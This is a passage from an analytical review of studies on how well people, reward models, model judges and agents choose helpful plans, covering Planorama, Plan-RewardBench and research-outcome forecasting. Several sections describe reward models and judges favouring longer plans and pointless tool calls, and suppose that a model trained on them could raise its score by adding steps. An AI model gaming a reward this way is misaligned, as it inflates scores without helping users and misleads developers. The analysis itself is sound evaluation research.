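The study also compares how well people did with plans they had chosen and plans they had rejected, which doesn't require labels for individual plans. Each voter picked a plan and then received one at random, which was the plan they had chosen about half the time. If people are good at choosing plans, they should do better on the ones they chose.

Balepur and colleagues found that participants did about as well either way, and that accuracy and speed rarely differed. Random assignment makes this a fair test because strong solvers and easy questions should be equally common in both groups. The averages include every execution by a voter, so it matters much less that only a few people tried each plan.

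In this comparison, the researchers also saw little sign that participants did better with their own choices. This answers an objection to majority voting: a plan that suits most people may not suit everyone, so participants might choose well for themselves even when the majority is wrong about the average user. If they did, a developer could solve the problem by learning each user's preferences.

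The result doesn't rule out a modest ability to choose the better plan. If voters, who were two-thirds of the participants, also contributed two-thirds of the executions, there were about 730 executions of chosen plans and 730 of rejected plans for each subject. With accuracy around 80%, the 95% margin on the difference between the two groups would be about 4 percentage points. Accounting for each person having answered many questions would widen it somewhat. If individual times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, the margin on the difference in time would be about 4 seconds.

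What a 4-point margin rules out depends on how much the plans differ. Suppose the better plan in each pair raises accuracy by 10 points and people pick it with probability h. When they get the plan they chose, they have the better one with probability h, and when they get the rejected plan, they have it with probability 1 − h. The expected difference in accuracy is therefore

(2h − 1) × 10 points.

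If the plans differed by 10 points on average, people who always picked the better plan would gain all 10 by getting their choice, and people who picked it 61% of the time would gain about 2. A measured difference of zero with a margin of 4 points would be compatible with people picking the better plan at any rate up to about 70%. If the plans differed by only 4 points on average, the experiment could have failed to detect a benefit even if people always picked the better plan, though they would also have had little to gain.

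This test could underestimate the value of choosing because voters had read both plans before they started. Someone who received the rejected plan might remember a useful idea from the other one and use it. Voters and non-voters performed similarly, which suggests that this wasn't widespread, but it could still have happened on particular questions.

The comparison suggests that, on these questions, getting the plan they preferred helped people only slightly, if at all. This doesn't show that preferences fail completely, but it is still a serious problem for a developer who wants to train a language model on such votes, because the training relies on the preferred plans being better.

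### Two misleading choices

The researchers read all 129 pairs in which most people preferred the less helpful plan, looking for reasons. One question was which country originated the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team from New Zealand. Most people preferred the plan to look for the country in a single search. When one participant tried this, the search tool returned a page about the Super Smash, a competition in which the team plays. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer right.

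A reader comparing these plans has good reason to prefer the one with less to do. Its weakness depends on how the search tool handles a long query, which the text of the plan doesn't show. Someone who had used the tool for a while might have guessed that shorter queries were safer. However, the detailed evidence comes from one person's search, so it is better evidence of how the plan could fail than of how often it did.

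In one maths problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In every game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. People had to work out how many three-point shots she averages per game. Most preferred a plan that works with totals for the whole season. The other plan works out one game at a time: 345 / 15 = 23 points per game, 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points from three-point shots, and 9 / 3 = 3 shots. Everyone who followed the game-by-game plan got the right answer, but only 30% of those who followed the totals plan did.

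Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the totals plan because it was familiar, since common advice is to add things up before dividing. But their description of the plan leaves out a step. Subtracting the points from free throws and two-point shots from the total leaves 345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points. They give the result as 45, which is the number of three-point shots, without mentioning that this requires dividing by 3. If the plan also left out that division, anyone who followed it exactly would have reached 135 / 15 = 9, which is wrong. The voters' mistake would then have been to overlook a missing step, which a careful reader could have noticed without trying the plan.

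The difference in accuracy here is also large enough to be fairly convincing. If ten people tried each plan, a gap between 30% and 100% accuracy would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. But with 300 pairs to choose from, one or two striking examples may still be partly due to chance. The researchers' explanations are best treated as hypotheses, because they are inferred from the plans and results, and participants were not asked why they voted as they did.

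### What the voters responded to

The researchers measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the average number of words per step, how many words it shared with the question, how varied its vocabulary was, and how easy it was to read. Across all the pairs, they used linear regression to predict the difference in votes between two plans from the differences in these features, and did the same for helpfulness.

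Voters preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. Each extra step reduced a plan's lead in the share of votes by about 12 percentage points in maths and 8 in trivia. In trivia, voters also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. In maths, they favoured plans with less varied vocabulary, which the researchers think may look more structured because every step starts in a similar way.

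In maths, none of these features reliably predicted which plan helped more. In trivia, plans with fewer or shorter steps tended to help more, so voters' preference for shorter plans was partly justified. The more helpful trivia plans also tended to score lower on readability. The researchers suggest that harder wording may have been more specific, though voters showed no preference for it.

The five features explained about 12% of the variation in votes in maths and 14% in trivia, after an adjustment for the number of features. For helpfulness, the adjusted figures were −2% in maths and 5% in trivia, where a negative value means that the features did no better than random numbers. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that superficial features drive preferences but not helpfulness. The features still leave most of the variation in votes unexplained.

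Some of the contrast may also come from noise in the helpfulness scores. Suppose the true differences in success rate between paired plans have a standard deviation of 10 points. With nine people per plan and success rates around 80%, chance adds a standard deviation of about 19 points. Even a formula that predicted every true difference exactly would then explain only about 22% of the variation in the observed differences. The votes are noisy too, so the regression can't show how much less predictable helpfulness really is.

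### Where people went wrong

Instead of asking people which plan they prefer, one could check whether each step is correct. To see whether this would find the unhelpful plans, the researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents at following the plans with the worst helpfulness scores. They used the calculations, searches and intermediate answers to work out what had gone wrong in each attempt.

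Sometimes the plan was wrong. For a question about the average number of branches per foot on several trees, one plan divided the average number of branches by the average height, which does not generally equal the average of the trees' individual ratios. Other plans were ambiguous. In a problem about a character called Jean, one step was to subtract the number of spots on her upper torso from an earlier result "to find the spots on her sides", and participants did not realise that this meant two calculations. A few people skipped steps or made a mistake when entering the answer.

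Most failures, though, came from carrying out a correct step badly. One plan was to find the cost of Jessica's bracelets by multiplying the number of letters in her name by the $2 price of a bracelet. A participant miscounted the letters and calculated 6 × 2 instead of 7 × 2. A program that checked the plan's logic would have found no error. Balepur and colleagues argue that a helpful plan also has to be simple enough to carry out without mistakes, clear enough to prevent misunderstandings, and engaging enough that people don't skip steps.

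This is plausible, but the failures don't show that the plans caused the errors. Someone might miscount the letters in "Jessica" with any plan for that question. The researchers also selected plans on which people had done badly, and because so few people used each plan, some of those poor results were probably due to chance. It would help to analyze failures on helpful plans too. If execution errors were much rarer there, that would suggest that something in the plans themselves made a difference.

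### How far the result applies

Each question in Planorama has a single correct answer, which people can usually find within three minutes using a calculator or Wikipedia. This makes results easy to measure, but many everyday plans involve longer tasks and less definite goals. People might be better at choosing a plan for work they know well, since they would have a clearer idea of what could go wrong. But they might be worse at judging a plan that takes weeks, because it can fail in more ways.

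The selection of questions could matter too, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o had failed. These may contain more traps than ordinary questions, and readers are likely to miss traps. But the researchers also corrected ambiguous questions and wrong answers, which may have made some of the questions easy. The selection also complicates comparisons with AI systems that use GPT-4o, since it had already failed the original versions.

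The pairs of plans were probably harder to tell apart than many that a developer would collect. Both plans for a question came from the same language model, under the same instructions to be brief and hide the answer, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. It would be easier to tell a sound plan from a careless one. But developers improving an already capable language model also have to choose between two reasonable plans, and the votes in Planorama were little help with that.

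## Reward models, model judges and agents tested on plans

Balepur and colleagues also tested eight stand-ins for people on Planorama's 300 pairs of plans. Six were reward models with high scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores a chosen answer above a rejected one. The other two used GPT-4o, once as a judge that read both plans and once as a ReAct agent that carried them out. The researchers ran the agent three times, then fitted the same kind of item response model to its answers and times as they had to people's, to determine which plan in each pair worked better for the agent.

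The table shows how often each stand-in picked the plan that most people chose, the plan people did better with, and the plan the agent did better with. Each cell gives the percentage for maths, then for trivia.

| | People's choices | People's success | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's votes | – | 52 / 56 | 55 / 49 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67 / 69 | 59 / 56 | 53 / 54 |
| GPT-4o as agent | 55 / 49 | 57 / 63 | – |
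| QRM | 60 / 66 | 56 / 51 | 43 / 37 |
| GRM | 53 / 64 | 55 / 51 | 39 / 41 |
| Skywork | 67 / 66 | 51 / 53 | 43 / 40 |
| Nemotron | 54 / 60 | 60 / 51 | 40 / 35 |
| InternLM2 | 57 / 61 | 57 / 53 | 41 / 38 |
| ArmoRM | 57 / 60 | 57 / 52 | 39 / 43 |

Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### Matching choices without finding the helpful plan

The judge and the Skywork reward model picked the same plan as most voters about two times in three. The other reward models did so between 53% and 66% of the time. The six reward models picked the plan that helped people between 51% and 60% of the time. Nemotron had the best result, 60% in maths, but scored only 51% in trivia.

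Of the six reward models, Skywork agreed most with voters on maths plans but came last at finding the helpful plan. Nemotron ranked first at finding the helpful plan and fifth at agreeing with voters. Gaps this small could be chance, but a developer has no reason from these results to assume that the reward model that agrees most with voters is also the best at finding helpful plans.

The judge picked the helpful plan slightly more often than the voters did. Over all 300 pairs, it agreed with the voters 68% of the time and picked the helpful plan 57.5% of the time. If its disagreements had been unrelated to whether the voters were right, it would have picked the helpful plan only about 51% of the time. By these figures, counting ties as half, it sided with the voters on roughly 74% of the pairs they got right and 61% of the pairs they got wrong. Balepur and colleagues suggest that someone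 who does not have to do the task may judge the plans with less bias. The margin of error on the 57.5% is nearly 6 points, so the judge's advantage is uncertain.

Combining the six reward models would not have helped much, because they mostly made the same picks. Any two agreed on 73% to 91% of pairs (about 82% on average), probably because they had similar training data. If each pick counts as +1 or −1, 82% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. Averaging six picks with that correlation reduces random error only as much as averaging 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.63), or about 1.4, independent picks.

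### Why reward models picked the wrong plans for the agent

All six reward models picked the plan that worked better for the agent less than half the time. On average, they rejected the better plan about 60% of the time. Balepur and colleagues warn that such reward models may be "adversarially helpful" if developers use them to choose plans for agents.

The number of steps in a plan offers an explanation for the trivia results. The researchers pooled the choices of the reward models and the judge and ran the same regression on them as on the human votes. Each extra step raised a plan's lead by about 17 percentage points among the models but lowered it by about 8 among people. A reward model would therefore tend to score the four-step castle plan above the three-step one. Plans with more steps tended to be less helpful, by similar amounts for people and for the agent.

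A plan with more steps looks thorough, and a reward model only has to read it. The agent following the plan has to reason, call a tool and submit an answer at every step, and a person has to do much the same. Each step takes time and adds another chance of error.

This explanation doesn't work for maths, where the number of steps had no detectable effect on the models' choices or on anyone's success. The reward models still agreed with the agent's results only 39% to 43% of the time. They favoured maths plans that repeated words from the question and had less varied vocabulary. The agent tended to do better with plans that had more varied vocabulary, but that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The measure of variety also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so it may partly reflect length.

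Together, the five surface features explained 37% of the variation in the models' choices in maths and 58% in trivia, after adjustment for the number of features. For human votes, the figures were 12% and 14%. Some of this difference must come from pooling seven models that mostly agree, which gives a less noisy total than the votes of about ten people. Still, a trivia plan's length, wording and overlap with the question are enough to predict much of how these models would rate it. A language model trained on these models' ratings could learn to raise its score by adding steps.

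### What carrying out a plan adds

The agent was the best predictor of people's success in trivia. Its results correctly predicted the more helpful plan in 94 of 150 pairs (63%), and guessing would give a result at least that far from half only about once in 400 tries. Even across the table's 18 figures for people's success, the chance of guessing producing such a result is below 5%. The agent's 57% in maths could be luck.

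The agent also did better than the voters, by 7 points in trivia and 5 in maths. The margin of error on its lead over all 300 pairs is about 8 points, so the data favour the agent but aren't conclusive. The agent agreed with the voters on only 55% of maths pairs and 49% of trivia pairs, so a developer who screened stand-ins for agreement with people's choices would have rejected the one that best predicted how people fared.

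Mistaken labels probably lower the agent's measured accuracy too. The assumptions that raised the estimate of the voters' accuracy from 54% to 61% would raise the agent's from 63% to about 85%, with a margin of error of more than 20 points.

People and the agent both searched for Wikipedia pages, and a query that leads one to the wrong page will often mislead the other. Their mistakes in maths may have less in common. For example, a person might miscount the letters in "Jessica", while a language model might count them correctly or miscount a different name.

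Reading a plan was a poor substitute for trying it, even when the same model did both. The GPT-4o judge picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 53% of the time in maths and 54% in trivia, though it had been asked about a human user. Because the judge and the agent often picked different plans, they could be more useful together than six similar reward models. If their errors are independent, and they are right 57.5% and 60% of the time, the plan they both pick should be the helpful one about 67% of the time. They would agree on only about half the pairs, and a developer would have to discard the rest or have people judge them.

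A more capable agent would not necessarily be a better stand-in. GPT-4o had failed the original versions of these questions without a plan, so it needed some help. An agent that already knows who built the castle can succeed with either plan, so we learn little from its results about which plan would help a person who doesn't know.

All these models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at choosing plans, and two studies from 2026 tested them on related tasks. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,858 pairs of websites that AI systems had built at a user's request. Users tried both sites for one to ten minutes before voting, so their votes were closer to ratings made after use than to choices between unused plans. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the votes 65.6% of the time from the code alone and 69.1% with a record of an agent clicking through each site.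 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear gain from the same records. For a reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes, the records raised agreement from 68.2% to 70.2%.

With so many pairs, Gemini's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Even clicking at random produced part of the benefit. Chi and colleagues also had models check whether 412 specific requirements worked in computer games, such as whether a player could stand on a platform. Accuracy was 77.0% for an agent that examined only the code and 81.6% for a judge that also had a record of play. Since 323 of the requirements were broken, a judge that called every requirement broken would be right about 78% of the 412.

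*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compares how well models and people judge the individual steps of agents that operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model judge tested, correctly identified a step's subgoal 97.0% of the time, against 98.4% for people. It came within 3.3 points of people at judging whether the agent had completed a subgoal. It was weaker at judging whether a task was feasible and whether a step made progress. The researchers attribute this partly to these questions being more subjective. More reasoning made models overestimate feasibility.

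A completed subgoal can be seen on the screen, but judging whether a plan is feasible partly means predicting what will happen. Someone who reads a plan before using it can only predict, so a model that assesses finished runs almost as well as people do could still be poor at choosing between unused plans.

### Scoring finished runs against a rubric

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, Plan-RewardBench, in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, so a judge sees what happened as well as what the agent intended. The tasks cover complex planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and cases where the tools are irrelevant or missing.

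The researchers collected 70% of the trajectories by running several agents on each task, which produced both successes and natural mistakes. They made the rest by altering trajectories, for example by dropping a user's constraint, changing a budget or making an agent repeat a failed call. Some of the alterations were small edits to a good trajectory that left its tool calls intact. Three model judges then scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for that type of task, and the researchers took the median. Large disagreements went to another review. The researchers then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if a separate model comparison confirmed the order. They also matched the trajectories in each pair roughly for length, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by choosing the longer one.

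A correct answer on this test is therefore one that matches how models applied a rubric. To check the labels, two people independently compared the trajectories in 291 pairs under the same rubrics. Wang and colleagues report the two people's agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. If both people chose each side equally often, they agreed on about 86% and 93% of pairs, respectively.

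The kappas are good evidence that people can apply the rubrics consistently. They are weaker evidence that the models' labels are right, because they measure agreement between people, not between people and the model panel. They also don't show whether a trajectory helped the user. The planning rubric gives its lowest score to an agent that invents a tool result, and most users would want that penalty, but it also penalises repeated calls that a user might never notice.

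| Kind of evaluator | Number tested | Average accuracy | Hard planning over several turns | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that score one trajectory | 6 | 53–69% | 49–66% | 49–59% |
| Reward models that compare two and explain | 3 | 65–66% | 59–62% | 57–62% |
| General models used as judges | 12 | 51–70% | 36–69% | 41–85% |

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, and the best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 69.2%. Larger reward models were not always more accurate, since one with 27 billion parameters averaged 53% and one with 7 billion averaged 67%. Strength on one kind of task also did not carry over to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best judge of safety refusals at 85% but scored 46% on hard planning over several turns. That category has only 73 pairs and a margin of error of about 11 points, so its score there is compatible with guessing.

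Accuracy held fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judges that read both trajectories in one prompt and more gradually for reward models that read one at a time. The exact figures beyond 32,000 tokens are uncertain because few pairs can have been that long, given that even the hard planning trajectories averaged about 6,500. A developer who wants to use a model judge to compare long plans should still test the judge at that length first.

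Wang and colleagues also describe the judges' mistakes. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often favoured the agent that finished the original task. After an error, judges gave credit for trying again even when the agent repeated the same failed call. When no tool was needed, they often penalised a direct answer and rewarded an agent that made pointless tool calls, which the researchers call an "effort bias". This resembles the preference for extra steps in Planorama's trivia plans, although the two tests used different models and labels. In both cases, an agent or plan writer could earn a higher score by doing or prescribing more work.

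### Choosing a plan to repair damage

Li and colleagues built a reward model to rank recovery plans and trained it on people's preferences rather than rubric scores. They asked people which plan they would want the agent to carry out if the harm had happened to them. Two people rated 130 of the 1,130 pairs, and they agreed little (kappa = 0.15).

If both raters chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.15 means that they agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 130 pairs. Such low agreement also limits how accurate any reward model can appear. If a share p of people would pick the more popular plan in a pair, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.575 when p is about 0.69. Even a reward model that always picked the more popular plan would match a single rater no more than about 69% of the time.

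Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in what people value: a quick repair may be less thorough, and a thorough one may interrupt a service. Carelessness or confusion could produce the same kappa, and the researchers would need to ask the same people again to tell these explanations apart. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also reports disagreement where personal taste matters. Its trained annotators agreed only moderately about replies tailored to a particular user. Reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, roughly the same as strong judges such as GPT-5.4. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, the models ordered about 60% of pairs as people did.

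People rated plans from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, which came from the reasons an earlier group of 20 people had given for their choices. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each quality affected the choice when the other seven stayed the same. An extra point raised the odds that people would choose a plan by about 29% for speed and 28% for focus on the core problem, but lowered them by 27% for comprehensiveness. Long-term prevention, side harms, communication and respect for the user's choices had no clear effect.

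Likelihood of success didn't clearly predict which plans people chose either. The estimate for an extra point ranges from 19% lower odds of being chosen to 17% higher. People may still have cared whether a plan would work, since someone who expects a plan to succeed may also rate it as fast and focused, and the regression can't cleanly separate ratings that move together. When each quality was analyzed separately, likelihood of success mattered more in some settings, such as incidents on AI platforms. But training a reward model on these choices would give it clear evidence that people like quick, narrow plans and little evidence that they like plans that work.

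Li and colleagues then tested whether such a reward model improves what an agent does. They set up 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. In one, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel and had to limit the damage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task. A small reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored the plans, and the agent received the highest-scoring one. In a second version, GPT-4.1 compared the plans using the eight qualities as a rubric. A third version had no separate planning stage.

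People then watched videos of two versions attempting the same task and chose the one that had done better. The researchers told them to count only actions the agent had completed, so they were judging results, and they had not suffered the harm themselves. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. The version with the reward model scored 120 points above the one without planning, which means winning about 67% of comparisons, and 45 points above the one with the rubric, which means winning about 56%.

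This is encouraging for learning from choices made in advance, because the system trained on them also did well when people judged the results. But both planning versions gave the agent a written plan and the third version didn't, so some of the 120 points may come from having any plan. Giving the agent one of the ten plans at random would have shown how many. The comparison with the rubric version tests only how the plan was chosen, but its 45-point difference is within the margin of error.

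The researchers also repeated the evaluation with GPT-4.1 as the judge, working from written summaries of the runs. Both planning versions still beat the third, but the top two switched places, with the reward model's version winning only 40% of comparisons with the rubric version. Li and colleagues attribute the switch to how close the two systems are. Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 had chosen the rubric version's plans and may have favored the results for the same reasons. Developers who compare ways of choosing plans should avoid judging the results with a model that chose some of the plans.

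### From ranking answers to writing them

A reward model that ranks existing plans correctly might still fail to make a language model write better ones. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a different task, writing titles for research papers. Its data set, Pref-LaMP, contains papers' abstracts and their real titles. A reward model has to score the real title above the title of a similar paper. A language model then writes its own title, and the researchers measure how closely its words match those of the real one.

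They used the reward models to guide the writing directly, with no further training of the language model. At each point, the system considers the likeliest next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

log-probability + λ × reward,

where λ sets how much the reward counts. This is cheaper than training a separate model for every user, but it requires the reward model to score unfinished sentences, whereas the ranking test uses complete titles.

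A general reward model picked the real title 85% of the time, and one adapted to individual authors did so 66% of the time. But with a language model of 7 billion parameters, titles generated with either one had an average overlap of 46.0 with the real titles, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 45.5 without a reward model. Another general reward model also ranked titles with about 85% accuracy but lowered the overlap to 38.9. Across all the methods, ranking accuracy and overlap had a slightly negative rank correlation of about −0.1.

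The scores may be nearly identical partly because the rewards changed the text very little. The correlation comes from only about nine methods, too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship. Overlap is also a narrow measure, because an excellent title can share few words with the author's. Wen and colleagues, who used reward models to select among finished answers, found that accuracy did predict the outcome fairly well. Ranking accuracy may therefore be a better guide when a developer generates several complete plans and keeps one than when a reward model steers the writing word by word.

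Rezk and colleagues also had each reward model compare the titles it had guided with those written without it. The general model with 85% accuracy scored the titles it had guided higher 99.9% of the time, although their overlap with the real titles was only half a point higher. Showing the language model relevant examples of the author's earlier preferences, without a reward model, worked better and raised the overlap to 48.9. Had the researchers relied on the reward model's scores, they would have reported almost perfect success and overlooked this simpler method. A developer who tunes a plan writer against a reward model and then checks the new plans with the same reward model could be misled in the same way.

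## Judgement and results compared in coding, study, writing and research

Planorama's participants were new to the questions and gained nothing by picking the better plan. Professionals deciding how to do their own jobs have more experience and more at stake, so they might judge better. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average.

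### Programmers who felt faster

The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They put their work through the project's normal review and reported how long each task had taken.

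For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with AI and, after the study, believed they had taken 80. The measured time was 119 minutes, with a confidence interval from 102 to 139. Among outside experts, economists had predicted about 61 minutes and machine learning researchers about 62.

The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, so their mistake was probably not about how long each task took. Nobody did a task twice, so they could not see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Someone who follows one castle plan is in the same position. After finishing the tasks, the programmers lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%.

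The rules also let programmers ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help. If they could always tell when it would save time, having the option should not have slowed them down, so the slowdown suggests that they chose poorly when to use AI, as well as misjudging its effect on their speed. They may have accepted some delay in return for easier work, but that can't be the whole explanation, since they thought they were saving time.

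The tools have since improved. In February, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, published estimates from a later study. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings could be much larger, mainly because more programmers had refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI (reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

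By late 2025, programmers who believed AI saved them time were probably right, but this is weak evidence that their judgement had improved, because they had believed the same thing when it was wrong. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or taking 67% less time. The gap between this figure and the experiment's 18% does not measure how far respondents misjudged the time saved, because the survey and the experiment covered different people and the experiment missed some of the keenest users. METR is also cautious about the survey figures. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew how far off earlier estimates had been.

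Two studies from 2024 had already found similar gaps. In *RealHumanEval*, Mozannar and colleagues gave programmers coding tasks and help from several language models, and found that programmers' preferences among the models did not track their performance with them. Balepur and colleagues found that the vocabulary mnemonics students rated as helpful were not always the ones that helped them learn the words, so the researchers used both ratings and learning results to train a model that writes mnemonics.

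### Research ideas before and after the work

A research proposal is a plan that can take months to carry out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and the others by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored them all.

The researchers then recruited 43 people to carry out one proposal each, assigned at random within topics they knew. The participants spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

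| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The effectiveness score was a prediction before the work was done, and afterwards it reflected whether the method had beaten existing ones in the experiments. The AI ideas lost 1.9 points on this measure and the human ideas lost less than 0.1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, those final leads could be due to chance.

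Random mistakes by the first reviewers would have affected both groups of ideas about equally. Instead, the reviewers overrated the AI ideas in particular.

The first reviewers were also poor at ranking ideas within each group. The effectiveness they predicted correlated with later effectiveness at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the reviewers ordered about 56% and 51% of pairs correctly, which is close to what voters managed with quiz plans. The 95% margins on these correlations exceed 0.4, though, so the reviewers may have had moderate ability that a study of this size couldn't detect.

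Reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, many assumed the method would succeed. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but judged the idea as if the experiments had gone well. Once there were results, reviewers noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

Some proposals also contained attractive steps that were too expensive to carry out. One AI idea excited reviewers because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The person carrying it out used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

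Participants spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the others, which might have lowered the AI ideas' later scores. But reviewers gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for how faithfully they had followed the proposals. The later scores are still opinions, though they come from people who had seen the experiments.

### Models trained on results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used results rather than experts' opinions as training labels. They took pairs of methods compared in the same published paper and recorded which one won on more benchmarks. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searches earlier papers.

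This system predicted the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Some of that gain may come from more consistent answers, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so the untrained model may have been better at picking winners than its 52% score makes it appear.

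The researchers also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a lead small enough to be chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts apparently guessed fairly independently, so asking more of them would not necessarily have helped.

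Published papers are an unusual source of results because researchers tend to publish methods that worked. For a harder test, Wen, Si and colleagues used 33 comparisons from the unpublished projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve, so this result only weakly supports using the system on new ideas.

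The system was also somewhat biased by surface features. The researchers identified 289 features that might distinguish the ideas it favoured, such as being more specialised. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a feature pointed to the winner, and still right 69% of the time when it pointed to the loser.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its training labels from public leaderboards and reports that inexpensive models trained on them match or beat frontier models. It does not show how much such a model would help researchers choose what to work on.

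Both kinds of model judge from text alone, but these models had a record of which option had worked, which the reward models tested on Planorama lacked. The results were easy to collect because thousands of papers had already printed them in tables. Nobody has a comparable archive of how people fared with different plans.

### Models that can run the experiment

Besides being trained on results, a model can try something, see the result and adjust. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model or expert designed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Everyone used the same agent and had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

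The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone made almost no difference.

This success depends partly on frequent feedback. Scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes, so a bad idea wasted little time. When the researchers hid the scoring method and scores from two older models on four problems, the models' efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its previous level. With so few problems, the drops could be due to chance, but their size suggests that much of the skill lies in responding to results.

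Predicting an experiment's result without running it was harder. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a forecast that the score won't change from last time and the maximum accuracy that random variation allows. A model that can run its experiments can therefore do better research than an expert while still misjudging many of them beforehand.

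Models were worse than the best experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Models' measured ability differed depending on whether they were judged against results or experts' preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research and scored them on agreement with experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. The 77% estimate comes from keeping only pairs that had a clear difference in score and on which researchers felt confident after discussion.

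The two tests cover different work and their best models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Safety research often has no quick result to measure, which is why Baig and colleagues used human judgement. Still, a developer who saw only the preference test would conclude that models are worse than experts at judging research, but not learn whether the proposals experts prefer lead to better work.

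### What people say they want from writing help

Developers sometimes ask people to explain their choices, hoping to learn what a good answer needs. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with behaviour. They wrote 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have AI help with.

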